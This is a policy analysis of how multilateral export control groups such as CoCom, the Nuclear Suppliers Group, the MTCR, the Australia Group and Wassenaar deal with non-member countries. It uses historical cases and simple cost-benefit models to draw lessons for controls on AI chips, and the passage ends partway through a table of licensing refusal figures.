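# How Export Control Regimes Bring Outsiders In, and What It Means for AI Chip Controls

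## Export control groups and the countries outside them

An export control regime, or supplier group, is an informal group of countries that agree on which exports to restrict and leave licensing to each member's own law. Of the four that operate today, one covers nuclear equipment, one covers missiles, one covers the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons, and one covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An older group, CoCom, coordinated Western restrictions on trade with the communist states during the Cold War. No treaty created any of these groups, and each has left out some countries that could supply the goods it restricts.

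Those outsiders are a standing problem because a supplier group works only if it includes the capable suppliers. When one government refuses a sale and a firm in another country makes it, the buyer gets the goods and only the exporter whose government refused loses out. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), written for the US Congress, gives this as the main reason Washington has coordinated its controls with other governments since 1949. A control achieves less and costs the home industry more where there is foreign availability, meaning that the target can get comparable goods from suppliers outside the controls. Eric Hirschhorn, a former US Commerce Department official, compared one-country controls to "damming half the river", a line that William Reinsch, who once held a similar post, repeats in *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*, a 2023 commentary for the Washington think tank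 CSIS.

Yet a group also becomes weaker if it bends its rules to admit a capable supplier. If a group requires members to give up any nuclear weapons programme before joining, but then admits a country that kept its own, governments that gave up theirs have reason to feel cheated, and the next applicant has reason to hold out for the same terms. This damages the group's credibility, which is the belief that members will apply the rules as written and that they gain more by keeping them than by breaking them.

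### Licenses, lists and diversion

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular foreign buyer, usually for a stated use. Officials may approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse it. "Export licenses are not bans", as the governments in the missile group, the MTCR, put it. To find out whether it needs a license, a company checks a control list, which sets out restricted items and their technical thresholds. The lists cover software and know-how as well as hardware. Many governments also have a "catch-all" rule that requires a license for an unlisted item if it may be intended for a weapons programme.

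For the most sensitive items, officials apply a presumption of denial, meaning they refuse an export unless the applicant persuades them to allow it. The clearest case is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose top category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems. These exports face an "unconditional strong presumption of denial" whatever their purpose, and members rarely license them. Members have agreed to an outright ban only on exporting factories that make these items.

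Governments also worry about diversion, in which goods pass from an approved buyer or country to a forbidden one after delivery. The usual defence is a re-export control, which bars the recipient from sending the goods to a third country without permission from the government that first licensed them. In nuclear trade, the importing government itself must promise to follow this rule.

When a company in a member country receives an order for a high-precision machine tool on the nuclear dual-use list, it applies for an export license. If officials look into the buyer and suspect the tool is for a weapons programme, they refuse the license and notify the other members. If the buyer then takes the same order to a company in a second member country, officials there consult the first government before approving a license. If the buyer instead goes to a company in a country outside the group, officials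 there have not received the notice and have no obligation to consult the first government.

### CoCom and its successors

The first export control group was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Ford (2022), in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, dates it to 1949. In Casey's account, the United States and eight Western European governments had agreed on their lists and set up the committee by January 1950. CoCom restricted exports of nuclear, military and dual-use goods to the Soviet Union, its allies and China. Members changed the lists only by consensus, and any member could veto another's most sensitive exports. The United States both applied for exceptions and used the veto more often than any other member. CoCom had no binding agreement and never more than 17 members, who kept its existence secret until 1953. They closed it on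 31 March 1994.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. It has 48 participating governments, including China and Russia. Its Trigger List covers items made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, whose export "triggers" a requirement for international inspection. A second list covers dual-use items. The group decides by consensus but does not rule on individual sales, and its guidelines have no legal force until a government writes them into national law.

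Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. It now has 35 members, called partners. They control exports of missiles, large drones, space rockets and the parts and technology that go into them. They make all decisions, including those on new members, by consensus. The regime is a political understanding, not a treaty, and has no system for verifying compliance.

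The Australia Group formed in 1985 in response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. The group began with 15 governments and had 42 countries and the European Union as participants at its June plenary (Australia Group, 2026). Participants require export licenses for 89 chemicals that can go into chemical weapons, for certain pathogens and for equipment that a weapons maker could use. Membership creates no legally binding obligations, although all participants belong to the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. A new country needs the consent of every participant and, according to the Australia Group's *Membership* page, must meet all the entry criteria without exception.

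The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia, once CoCom's main target. Its lists cover conventional arms and many dual-use goods, including electronics and computers, so it is the natural place for controls on chips. Its *About Us* page states that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states. Plenary decisions require consensus, but each government decides on its own exports. Members can object to another member's sale but cannot stop it, which is the sharpest difference from CoCom.

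All five groups decide by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. The later groups differ from CoCom in who may apply. Casey describes CoCom as "restricted", limited to a chosen set of partners with a common adversary, and the later groups as "conditionally open", because any state may petition to join if it accepts published commitments. Casey adds that, in practice, politics has also affected admissions.

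### The treaty behind the nuclear rules

Nuclear suppliers apply a further test to outsiders, based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only five qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts full-scope safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all of its nuclear material, not only imported items.

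The treaty also binds suppliers, though less tightly than the NSG's guidelines do. Under Article III, a party may supply nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the nuclear material involved comes under safeguards. In principle, a buyer could meet that condition by admitting inspectors to one imported reactor while running a secret plant elsewhere. The NSG makes full-scope safeguards a condition for supplying Trigger List items to any non-nuclear-weapon state, so a country with even one uninspected plant cannot buy a reactor from a member.

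India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT. South Sudan, independent since 2011, has not joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iranian members of parliament debated leaving in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The treaty recognizes only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal. India and Pakistan have both applied to join the NSG, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, reports that members have turned them down each time because they are outside the treaty.

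### Suppliers, conduits and buyers

India's trouble with the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began with what India could make. Other countries outside a control group matter because they are on a trade route or have money to spend, so the group's reason for dealing with them varies.

A rival supplier can undercut the group directly by selling what members refuse to sell. It has the strongest case for membership because its absence does the most harm. If it rejects the group's entry terms, or the treaty behind them, it is a holdout, and the group must either tolerate its sales or change the terms.

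A conduit makes few or none of the goods on the control lists, but they pass through its ports or stay on its territory. Casey points out that coordination matters even when no foreign firm makes the item, because someone still has to stop unauthorized re-export. The Australia Group reflects this in its entry criteria, which require an applicant to be "a manufacturer, exporter or transshipper" of the goods the group controls. A host is similar to a conduit; it keeps the goods, and the question is who gets to use them there.

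Supplier groups have the least to gain from admitting countries that mainly want to buy, since they have little need for a customer's vote. Wassenaar, for example, requires applicants to produce or export arms or industrial equipment. Joining does not guarantee supply either. The MTCR's partners have stated that membership does not entitle a country to another partner's technology or oblige any partner to provide it. But a buyer that is refused can become a rival supplier. A. Baskaran's 2001 study of India's space programme, cited by Casey, concluded that a country under controls can reach a threshold capability if it invests heavily for fifteen to twenty years. For some purposes, a delay of that length is all the controlling governments want.

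Many countries fit more than one of these descriptions, and few are outside every arrangement. India belongs to the MTCR, the Australia Group and Wassenaar, but not the NSG. China belongs to the NSG but none of the other three. Brazil belongs to the NSG and the MTCR, but not Wassenaar. No Gulf or Southeast Asian country belongs to the NSG, the MTCR or Wassenaar.

### Four ways in

Governments have used four routes to bring outsiders into line with a group's controls.

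- Cooperation without membership: an outsider quietly runs similar controls and gets easier trade in return, as Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland did as CoCom's "cooperating countries".
- Adherence: an outsider promises to follow a group's rules without becoming a member, as Albania and Montenegro did with the Australia Group in 2025.
- Conditional admission: members grant accession, which is full membership with a say in decisions, in return for specific changes in policy, as when Russia entered Wassenaar after agreeing, by Ford's account, not to sell Iran plutonium reprocessing equipment.
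- Waiver: members lift a rule for one named country that does not meet it, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008).

### Why AI chips raise the question again

Advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, have no supplier group of their own. The United States imposed its main controls on their sale to China in October 2022, under its own law, and then sought matching measures from the few other places that make chips or chipmaking tools. Reinsch reports that Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan agreed to similar controls within months. They did so outside Wassenaar, where Russia's membership had made consensus "virtually impossible" and where members have no procedure for expelling anyone. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made consensus even harder to reach in the missile group,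 where both countries are partners. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* pointed out in 2022 that Singapore, Israel and Taiwan have significant chip industries but are not members of Wassenaar. Chips add a difficulty that reactors and rockets do not, because a company can use them remotely by renting computing power in a foreign data center, without the chips crossing another border. A country that only houses the chips therefore has some control over who uses them, and India, the Gulf states, Brazil and the countries of Southeast Asia all have reason to want such data centers. Neither Wassenaar's entry test nor the Australia Group's was written for countries that only host the goods: Wassenaar's covers producers and exporters, and the Australia Group's adds only countries that transship them.

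## Why a supplier group admits an outsider, and what it risks

Accession is an exchange that either side may decide is not worth making. The outsider gives up some export sales and takes on the work of policing its own firms, expecting suppliers to refuse its orders less often. The members benefit because a buyer they refuse has one fewer place to go, but they have to share their rules with a government that may want different ones.

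### What the outsider gets

In money terms, joining pays when

(d_out − d_in) × V > S + K

d_out is the chance that suppliers refuse an order while the country is outside the group, and d_in is the chance once it is a member. V is the yearly value to the country of the controlled goods it wants to import. S is what it loses on export sales that the rules forbid, and K is the cost of running controls (licensing staff, customs checks and prosecutions).

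A hypothetical country wants to buy $1 billion of controlled goods a year. Suppliers refuse 40 percent of its orders while it is outside the group and would refuse 10 percent if it joined, so membership is worth $300 million a year. If joining makes it lose $120 million in sales and spend $50 million on controls, its net gain is $130 million.

Suppose a firm in another country outside the group starts selling a comparable product cheaply. When a member refuses an order, the country can now buy a substitute worth 80 percent as much to it, so it loses only a fifth of the value of the goods. V in the formula falls to $200 million, and the gain from joining falls to $60 million. The members' offer is the same, but the country no longer has a reason to accept it. On these figures, joining stops being worthwhile once the substitute is worth more than about 43 percent as much as the original.

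| Invented case (money in $ million a year) | d_out | d_in | V | Gain from joining | S + K | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 300 | 170 | Yes |
| Cheap alternative supplier | 0.4 | 0.1 | 200 | 60 | 170 | No |
| Members go on refusing after it joins | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 100 | 170 | No |
| Members grant a waiver first | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 170 | No |
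| Cheap alternative, but members make good the lost sales | 0.4 | 0.1 | 200 | 60 | 50 | Yes |

The third row is a risk for applicants because the MTCR's partners do not promise one another technology. Formal status may also matter less than reputation. Kaplow (2015), writing on the nuclear treaty, notes that governments punish broken commitments unevenly and looks for the reason in what they can tell about a country's underlying preferences. If that is right, two members with the same formal status can face different chances of being refused technology.

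The fourth row shows why the order of concessions matters. A waiver lowers d_out for a country that has not joined, so it gives that country part of the benefit that membership was supposed to provide. In the last row, the members compensate the outsider for its lost trade. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) describes such a deal in the mid-1970s, when France agreed under American pressure to drop its sale to South Korea of a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, provided it received compensation.

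For a rival supplier, the large term is usually S. For a conduit, it is K plus the transit business it would lose. A country that mainly wants to buy has a large V and little to give up, so it gains most from joining. The formula leaves out prestige and the value of a vote, either of which could change a close decision.

### What the group gets and what it pays

An outsider does damage beyond its own sales, because its presence changes the terms that every other seller offers. Gheorghe describes how sellers in the nuclear market who feared losing an order cut their prices, offered better equipment and asked fewer questions about its use. In 1951 France agreed to study and then build a research reactor for India over five years, under the supervision of the French atomic energy commission. Indian officials let the British know that other governments were interested. In 1955 Britain supplied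 a better design and left India with more control over it.

Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers can arrange 210 different contests among four of them. If nine of the ten join a group and act as one, the buyer can still play the group off against the remaining supplier. By this arithmetic, the last capable outsider is worth more to the group than any supplier that joined earlier, so it can demand more for joining.

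Members can also keep a supplier out and punish its customers. After the Cold War the United States tried to bring the remaining suppliers into the NSG. By Gheorghe's count it succeeded with Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa and failed with India, Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan. Members treated purchases from those six as black-market deals, and few buyers took the risk. Gheorghe names two exceptions, Iran and North Korea, which both obtained Pakistani enrichment technology. Two leaks in more than twenty years is a good record for trade controls, but North Korea built a bomb and Iran came close to being able to build one.

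Admitting an outsider can reduce leakage, but it has three drawbacks for the group. The group may have to loosen its rules to make the outsider eligible. It may also anger countries that met the original terms. And because the group decides by consensus, the newcomer can block any later decision. The benefit is less certain than the drawbacks, because leakage falls only if the new member actually spends K on enforcement. A government that joins and then neglects enforcement gets the lower refusal rate and keeps its forbidden sales.

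### Common terms, side deals and exclusion

Members seldom offer every outsider the same terms, and Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains why unequal treatment can be the cheapest policy. Verdier treats the nuclear powers and their fellow suppliers as a single buyer. What they want to buy is other countries' promise not to build nuclear weapons. Each of those countries worries about one local rival. The more intense the rivalry (z), the more the promise costs it, and the more expensive a bomb would be to build (c), the less it gives up. The founders can reward a country for joining, penalize it for staying out, and penalize it for joining and cheating. It joins if

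reward ≥ z − c − penalty for staying out

and the condition is the same whether or not its rival joins. A heavier penalty lets the founders get by with a smaller reward.

The founders must then choose between one treaty for all and separate deals. A treaty has to offer every country enough to satisfy the most reluctant one, so the others receive more than they needed. A separate deal pays each country only what it needs but takes a negotiation every time. Suppose ten countries need payments of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and any negotiation costs 3. One treaty covering all ten costs 10 × 10 + 3 = 103. Ten separate deals cost 55 + 30 = 85. A treaty for the three countries that need the least, with separate deals for the other seven, costs 82, less than either. If a country's promise is worth only 12 to the founders, they will leave out the tenth, because a separate deal with it would cost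 13.

Verdier finds all three treatments in the history of the NPT. Mexico, Peru and Senegal signed quickly on the standard terms. NATO members, South Korea and Taiwan also needed American protection, threats or both. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and faced restrictions on nuclear trade. To test the pattern, Verdier estimated how various conditions affected the rate at which 157 countries ratified the treaty. A long-running rivalry with a neighbour cut the rate by 41 percent, and a defence guarantee from a superpower raised it by 71 percent. Richer and more populous countries, which could better afford a bomb, were slower to ratify. But Latin American countries in the Rio Pact, a defence treaty with the United States, joined more slowly than others despite the guarantee, and Verdier has no ready explanation.

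In the model, founders who press reluctant countries to join by raising the penalty for staying out must also punish cheating more severely. For a country with a z − c of 8 and an even chance of cheating undetected, a penalty of 2 for staying out requires a reward of 6 and a punishment for cheating of 10. If the penalty for staying out rises to 5, the reward can fall to 3, but the punishment for cheating must rise to 13. Verdier attributes this to pressure bringing in countries with more to lose from compliance, which are harder to keep honest. The MTCR, unlike the NPT, has no inspectors, so a reluctant recruit there has both a motive to cheat and a fair chance of getting away with it.

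Verdier's model leaves out resentment. A country on the standard terms already receives more than it needed to join, so it has no reason to leave when a neighbour gets a better deal. An exception can still do harm if founders stop penalizing one country for staying out, because others may conclude that the penalty has shrunk for them too. Verdier notes that the rewards agreed earlier would then no longer be enough. Part of the dispute over exceptions is therefore whether governments judge their own deal by what it gives them or by what others got.

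### Who does the enforcing

In Verdier's account, the founders can give up on a few countries that would demand too much to join. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, place the limit in the burden of enforcement instead. Most countries, they argue, comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. A minority want the bomb anyway, and the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to coerce them, having learned from experience that allies became difficult once they had nuclear weapons. The superpowers could sustain this arrangement only because the minority was small.

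To use invented numbers, if 95 of 100 countries comply unprompted and holding each of the other five in line costs 10, the total is 50. If an exception then makes ten of the willing countries reconsider, and they too must be held in line, the total triples to 150, even if the exception concerned only one country. Resentment can therefore raise the cost of holding countries in line, an effect that Verdier's model does not allow for.

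Some scholars doubt this theory's account of history and how far it applies. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), Leopoldo Nuti, a historian of the Cold War, argued that the superpowers colluded mainly because the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear strength and both sides needed to stabilize Europe, where West Germany was Moscow's main worry. He considered difficult allies a lesser cause. In the same forum, Julia Macdonald asked who would pay for enforcement with only one superpower left, and whether China would share the Soviet interest in colluding. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, warns that growing rivalry among the great powers is eroding the cooperation on which the system rested.

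Gheorghe reaches a similar worry by looking at the nuclear market. Great powers want to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and their best tool is a group of suppliers that acts together. They can build one when there are few of them and their rivalry is mild. Of the ten countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2014, seven did so by 1974, before the NSG existed, and two between 1975 and 1990. North Korea was the tenth, but South Africa gave up its weapons, so the number of nuclear-armed countries did not grow after 1990. As power spreads among several rivals, Gheorghe expects suppliers to compete again and more countries to get the bomb.

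The timing fits Gheorghe's argument, but ten cases are too few to separate the effect of the NSG from that of the NPT, which is only five years older, or of the alliances that Verdier found so important. Gheorghe acknowledges that the treaty, the inspectors and the NSG worked together, but considers the NSG the most important.

The sharpest disagreement is over how well the NSG worked in the late Cold War. Gheorghe calls it highly effective, because members largely stopped selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Verdier says it had broken down. It did not meet for thirteen years and left its Trigger List unchanged while the technology advanced. The United States, Canada and Australia, which controlled most uranium, were at odds with France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium, which were willing to sell sensitive plants. Between 1977 and 1991 the rate at which countries ratified the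 NPT fell to about half its level before and after, and four parties to the treaty, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, began cheating on it. Other things also happened in those years that could have affected ratification, so the drop is weak evidence that the suppliers' quarrel slowed it. The unchanged Trigger List is stronger evidence that the group had broken down.

One of Gheorghe's own cases supports Verdier here. In 1978 a French firm agreed to sell Romania shielded chambers for separating plutonium, on easier inspection terms than the Americans had asked for. Romanian scientists used the chambers to extract plutonium in the mid-1980s. Yet two years before that deal, South Korea had failed to buy a whole reprocessing plant after Washington put pressure on France, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. The 1976 guidelines evidently restrained the largest sales even as the group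 lost its ability to adapt.

### In what order to let countries in

In Verdier's account, the founders sort countries once, by what it would take to win each one's cooperation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that a group which starts with the governments keenest to cooperate, and admits others as their preferences come closer, ends up with deeper cooperation than one that admits everyone at the start.

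Suppose five governments would accept rules up to strictness 10, 9, 8, 5 and 3, respectively. If all five write the rules by consensus, the result cannot exceed 3. If the first three write them, they can settle on 8 and ask anyone who joins later to accept it. A newcomer cannot then loosen the rules, since any founder can object, but it can block the founders if they all later want to move to 9. Because consensus makes it harder to adopt new rules than to keep old ones, late admission is safest when the rules already cover what matters.

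The harm from waiting depends on the outsider. Strict rules raise S, the sales an outsider must give up to join, so a country with a thriving export trade may never find joining worthwhile. Meanwhile it keeps selling and improving its products. If the founders hold nearly all the supply, they can wait for an outsider's views to change. But if the outsider can already make the goods, each year of waiting strengthens its position, and the founders may do better to bargain early.

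### Four tests of credibility

Verdier and Gheorghe differ over the 1980s partly because Verdier measures treaty ratifications and cheating, while Gheorghe measures sales and bombs. Credibility is a belief, so it cannot be observed directly, but its loss should show in four kinds of conduct. Testing for each means comparing the years before and after an admission or a waiver and checking what else changed at the time.

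1. Do members still refuse sales that the rules forbid? The evidence is in orders that governments turned down, cancelled or let through. A falling number of refusals is ambiguous, since buyers stop asking when they expect a no. Completed sales that break the rules are much clearer evidence.

2. Do other countries demand the same exception? Gheorghe gives an example from outside the supplier groups. The United States had persuaded the United Arab Emirates to give up enrichment and reprocessing in return for nuclear cooperation. After the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep enriching, the Emirates announced that they no longer felt bound by that promise. Saudi Arabia has likewise cited Iran's rights in refusing to renounce its own. Demands are cheap to make, so they count for most when members grant them or when a country drops a commitment it had already accepted.

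3. Do compliant countries stay compliant? Kaplow (2014) describes a "track record mechanism": where a government's willingness to comply depends on others doing the same, news about their conduct can change its own. The signs to look for are withdrawals, secret programmes and resistance to tighter inspection. Verdier found little sign that countries simply follow the crowd, since a growing total of ratifications did not speed up the rest. Ratification by neighbours did seem to help, though the statistical evidence was thin. If that carries over to exceptions, the reaction should appear first among the favoured country's neighbours and rivals.

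4. Can the group still update its rules? A control list loses value as technology changes, even if every member applies it faithfully. The NSG's Trigger List stood still for thirteen years because suppliers who were already inside had fallen out, so a frozen list after an admission is evidence against the newcomer only if the newcomer, and not an older member, was the one that blocked the change.

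## Cooperation without membership: CoCom and the neutral countries

Austria, Finland, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland did not join CoCom when it began work in 1950. All five wanted to stay outside the Cold War alliances, and a neutral government could hardly sit on a committee that decided which goods to withhold from one side. But Swedish and Swiss factories could make many of the goods that CoCom members had stopped selling to the East. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how Czechoslovak officials tried in the early 1950s to buy through Sweden and Switzerland what CoCom countries would no longer sell them directly.

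Sales by neutral countries supplied the communist countries with controlled goods and also weakened CoCom's own controls. European members did not want to keep an item on the control list if the communist countries could get it elsewhere, so a few Swiss sales could lead the whole group to drop a restriction. American officials therefore cared much more about getting the neutrals to run "parallel" controls than about whether they joined.

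### Sweden and Switzerland in 1951

Washington had leverage over Sweden and Switzerland because both needed American exports. The Special Committee on East–West Trade's *Trade Between the Soviet Bloc and Sweden and Switzerland*, a 1951 memorandum for the US National Security Council, set out what each country stood to lose in its relations with the Soviet bloc. Sweden depended on Polish coal and coke, hoped for compensation for Swedish property that eastern governments had nationalized, and feared upsetting the military situation around the Baltic. Switzerland did only about 6 percent of its trade with the bloc. It received no direct American aid that Washington could threaten to cut off. But Washington could withhold export licenses, and by then it had almost stopped issuing them to Switzerland for the most strategic goods.

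Sweden moved first, agreeing in October 1950 to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. It also said that its own war materials went only to "traditional" customers, none of them behind the Iron Curtain. The Americans wanted more, so they limited and delayed sales of strategic materials to Sweden. In June 1951 the US ambassador, Walton Butterworth, reached an unofficial agreement with Dag Hammarskjöld, a senior Swedish official. Sweden repeated its assurance on American goods and promised to avoid selling its own strategic goods to communist countries "if possible". The ball-bearing maker SKF, which the Americans had pressed directly, went further than its competitors in CoCom countries.

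The Swedish government then had to enforce a policy it would not acknowledge. Companies needed its approval to sell goods on CoCom's lists to communist countries. According to Jensen-Eriksen, when the government refused, it told the company to hide the reason from the customer by claiming a shortage of capacity or raw materials.

Switzerland insisted on a quota. It had already introduced import and re-export controls, and it offered to keep strategic exports at their "normal" level (*courant normal*), the average for 1949–50, so that it would not gain from the restrictions CoCom countries had accepted. The British and French governments found this satisfactory, but the Americans did not. Harold Linder of the State Department went to Bern in July 1951 to negotiate, and telegrams to Washington record the figures behind the dispute.

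The Swiss estimated their "normal" exports of the most strategic goods at about $5 million a year and proposed that amount as the quota for new orders, on top of existing contracts (Patterson 1951, *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State*). Deliveries under those contracts came to about $6 million in 1951 alone, so total exports could have reached $11 million, roughly double the "normal" level and nearly four times the 1947–48 average of about $3 million. The proposed quotas also included $1 million of goods that Switzerland did not produce, such as nickel and diamonds, and could only have re-exported.

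At the next meeting Linder said that the American objective was "no quota", and the Swiss replied that an embargo was "impossible" in their position. When one of them asked what would happen to Swiss applications for American export licenses, Linder answered that he could not recommend approving them under the circumstances. Patterson reported that the whole American delegation thought the Swiss had been shaken.

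Later that month Linder and Jean Hotz, who led the Swiss side, reached an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement". Under the Hotz-Linder agreement, Switzerland cut its exports of many strategic goods from the normal level to an "essential" one (*courant essentiel*). The compromise set lower quotas than the Swiss had first offered but imposed no full embargo, and its limits were somewhat looser than those CoCom members had accepted.

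The agreement did little harm to Swiss trade. Exporters filled only part of their essential quotas in 1952, and only machine exports suffered noticeably. In September 1954, after CoCom had eased its own embargo, the Swiss government ended the agreement but kept restricting exports. Because the agreement had been oral, the government could call these controls its own "autonomous" policy. Swiss officials had warned as early as 1949 that if talks with the Americans became public, they would have to flatly deny any intention to cooperate.

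### Screening in Austria and Finland

Austria and Finland had less room to choose. Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955, while Finland bordered the Soviet Union and had to ship it war reparations until 1952. Western governments worried that goods would leak through both countries, but also that strict controls would damage their economies and strengthen local communists. CoCom therefore treated both countries partly as targets of its controls. Members could sell them what they needed for normal peacetime use. But members refused them most munitions, watched shipments closely and reported strategic exports to them to CoCom's secretariat.

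Officials in both countries also helped to enforce the controls. In 1948, American and Austrian authorities set up a joint system to stop strategic sales to communist countries. In Vienna and Helsinki, an American "Screening Committee" monitored shipments from the United States, and some local officials worked secretly with the American and British officers who ran the embargo. Finland made no agreement, official or unofficial, and its cooperation rested on personal trust between American diplomats and Finnish officials and industrialists. In early 1950 the Americans told CoCom that they had found no diversion of the strategic goods they sold to Finland. But Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, who published the first full study of CoCom in 1968 without access to confidential files, thought that Finland's ties to Moscow made cooperation "unthinkable".

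The arrangements had limits. Finland stopped re-exports of Western goods but refused to stop selling its own tankers and copper to the Soviet Union, because communist countries bought a fifth to a quarter of its exports. CoCom took many of these goods off its lists in 1954 and 1958, so by the end of the decade Finland's sales no longer did much to undermine the embargo. Austria's informal screening had worked because the government already controlled trade for other reasons. When it liberalized trade in December 1955, it lost its ability to track imports and exports closely.

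### What the neutrals gained and lost

The neutrals supplied about half of non-communist countries' exports to communist Europe during the Korean War, and still close to 40 percent at the end of the 1950s. These figures are poor evidence of leakage because they cover all goods, not only strategic ones, and because trade between other Western countries and the East had fallen sharply. But they suggest that the neutrals gave up few sales in return for American supplies.

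The neutral countries' larger loss was in bargaining power. Denmark, as a CoCom member, could join Norway in blocking American proposals it disliked, while each neutral faced Washington alone and had to keep proving that it could be trusted. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings from Sweden bought them from NATO countries instead, and concluded that the Swedes were "more Catholic than the Pope". This suggests that customers were not fooled when neutral governments denied cooperating. Deniability still let those governments avoid public responsibility, and the Soviet Union could choose whether to make an issue of what it suspected.

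Anti-communism, as well as fear of losing American supplies, helps explain why the neutral countries cooperated. A British diplomat thought that the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians", and the owners of Finnish companies were mostly anti-communist. Ireland traded little with the East, so it could limit that trade at little cost to show that it was anti-communist. Washington was therefore pressing governments and companies that already sympathized with it, and it could not count on such sympathy when it turned to Asia and Latin America three decades later.

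### Third Country Cooperation

By the 1980s, companies outside CoCom were making more of the controlled goods, partly because Western manufacturers had moved factories abroad. In Sweden, smugglers had set up companies solely to re-export computers to the Soviet bloc. Sweden tightened its rules after publicity over diverted American VAX computers. It had begun issuing end-use certificates for sensitive American computers in 1982, with inspections before delivery and every twelve months afterwards. At the end of 1984, Austria adopted its own "autonomous" system, under which shipments kept any restrictions imposed by their country of origin. The *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* record that officials in both countries described these changes to a delegation from the US National Academies in 1986. Austrian customs officers still disliked seizing goods in transit, and Moscow accused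 Sweden of "catering" to the Americans.

In 1984 CoCom members began a programme, later called Third Country Cooperation, to reach similar arrangements with more countries. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) describes how a CoCom subcommittee sorted about twenty non-member countries by whether they shared CoCom's aims and how well they controlled exports. Australia, New Zealand and South Korea shared those aims, but South Korea lacked adequate controls. The European neutrals did not share the aims but applied some controls. Singapore, Malaysia and India did neither.

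Members divided these countries among themselves and asked each one for five things:

- documents confirming that controlled goods had arrived where the buyer said they would;
- control over re-exports of goods from CoCom countries;
- control over its own exports of goods on CoCom's lists;
- help with checks on buyers before licensing and after delivery;
- cooperation in enforcement, including in ports and free-trade zones.

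No agreement reached by 1987 came close to meeting all the American demands. Most agreements with the European neutrals covered selected Western goods but not the neutrals' own products. Few other CoCom members pursued the programme actively, and some disliked asking foreign governments to enforce another country's rules.

Washington offered easier licensing in return. American law required the government to treat countries with controls comparable to CoCom's much as it treated members, and officials granted the benefits one at a time as a country made progress. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists nine benefits. The simplest let American firms export less sensitive goods without an individual license. More valuable ones allowed a country to re-export American goods without asking Washington each time.

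Singapore signed a memorandum of understanding in 1987 and received two benefits that October, one for less sensitive goods and one for sales to its government agencies. The National Academies' panel considered neither very valuable. A 1988 law then made almost all of the benefit for less sensitive goods available to non-communist countries whether or not they had cooperated. South Korea also signed in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify the memorandum until 1989, and its first benefits were due in late 1990. Switzerland and Finland had signed nothing, yet by July 1989 they had every benefit except the one reserved for trade among CoCom members. American officials evidently granted benefits for working controls, with little regard for whether a country had signed a memorandum.

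Cooperating countries received benefits but had no vote in CoCom and took no part in reviewing the lists. If one wanted an exception for one of its own sales, it had to find a member to submit the request. The panel expected this to become a serious weakness as these countries began to make more advanced goods, because their governments would be less willing to let a committee they could not join decide on valuable exports.

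Outside Europe, the Soviet threat that had led to CoCom mattered little. Asian governments worried more about regional instability, and generally saw cooperation as a way to raise their standing and placate Washington during disputes over import quotas and patents. Brazil and Argentina tended to link any help on East-West trade to looser American controls on nuclear exports.

### The licensing record and the "hollow" threat

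The United States had also threatened to restrict high-technology exports to countries that did not cooperate. The panel called this threat "hollow", chiefly because American industries needed these markets and the countries could easily buy elsewhere. It also cited official statistics that showed little difference between countries that cooperated and those that did not. The figures below come from the panel's table and combine approved and refused applications.

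| Country | Arrangement | Refused, 1987 | Refused, 1989 | Average processing, 1989 (business days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Informal | 5 of 2,475 | 1 of 1,638 | 9 |
| Finland | Informal | 2 of 833 | 1 of 566 | 9 |
| Austria | Informal | 5 of 896 | 4 of 535 | 13 |
| Singapore | Memorandum, 1987 | 26 of 1,586 | 3 of 1,297 | 10 |
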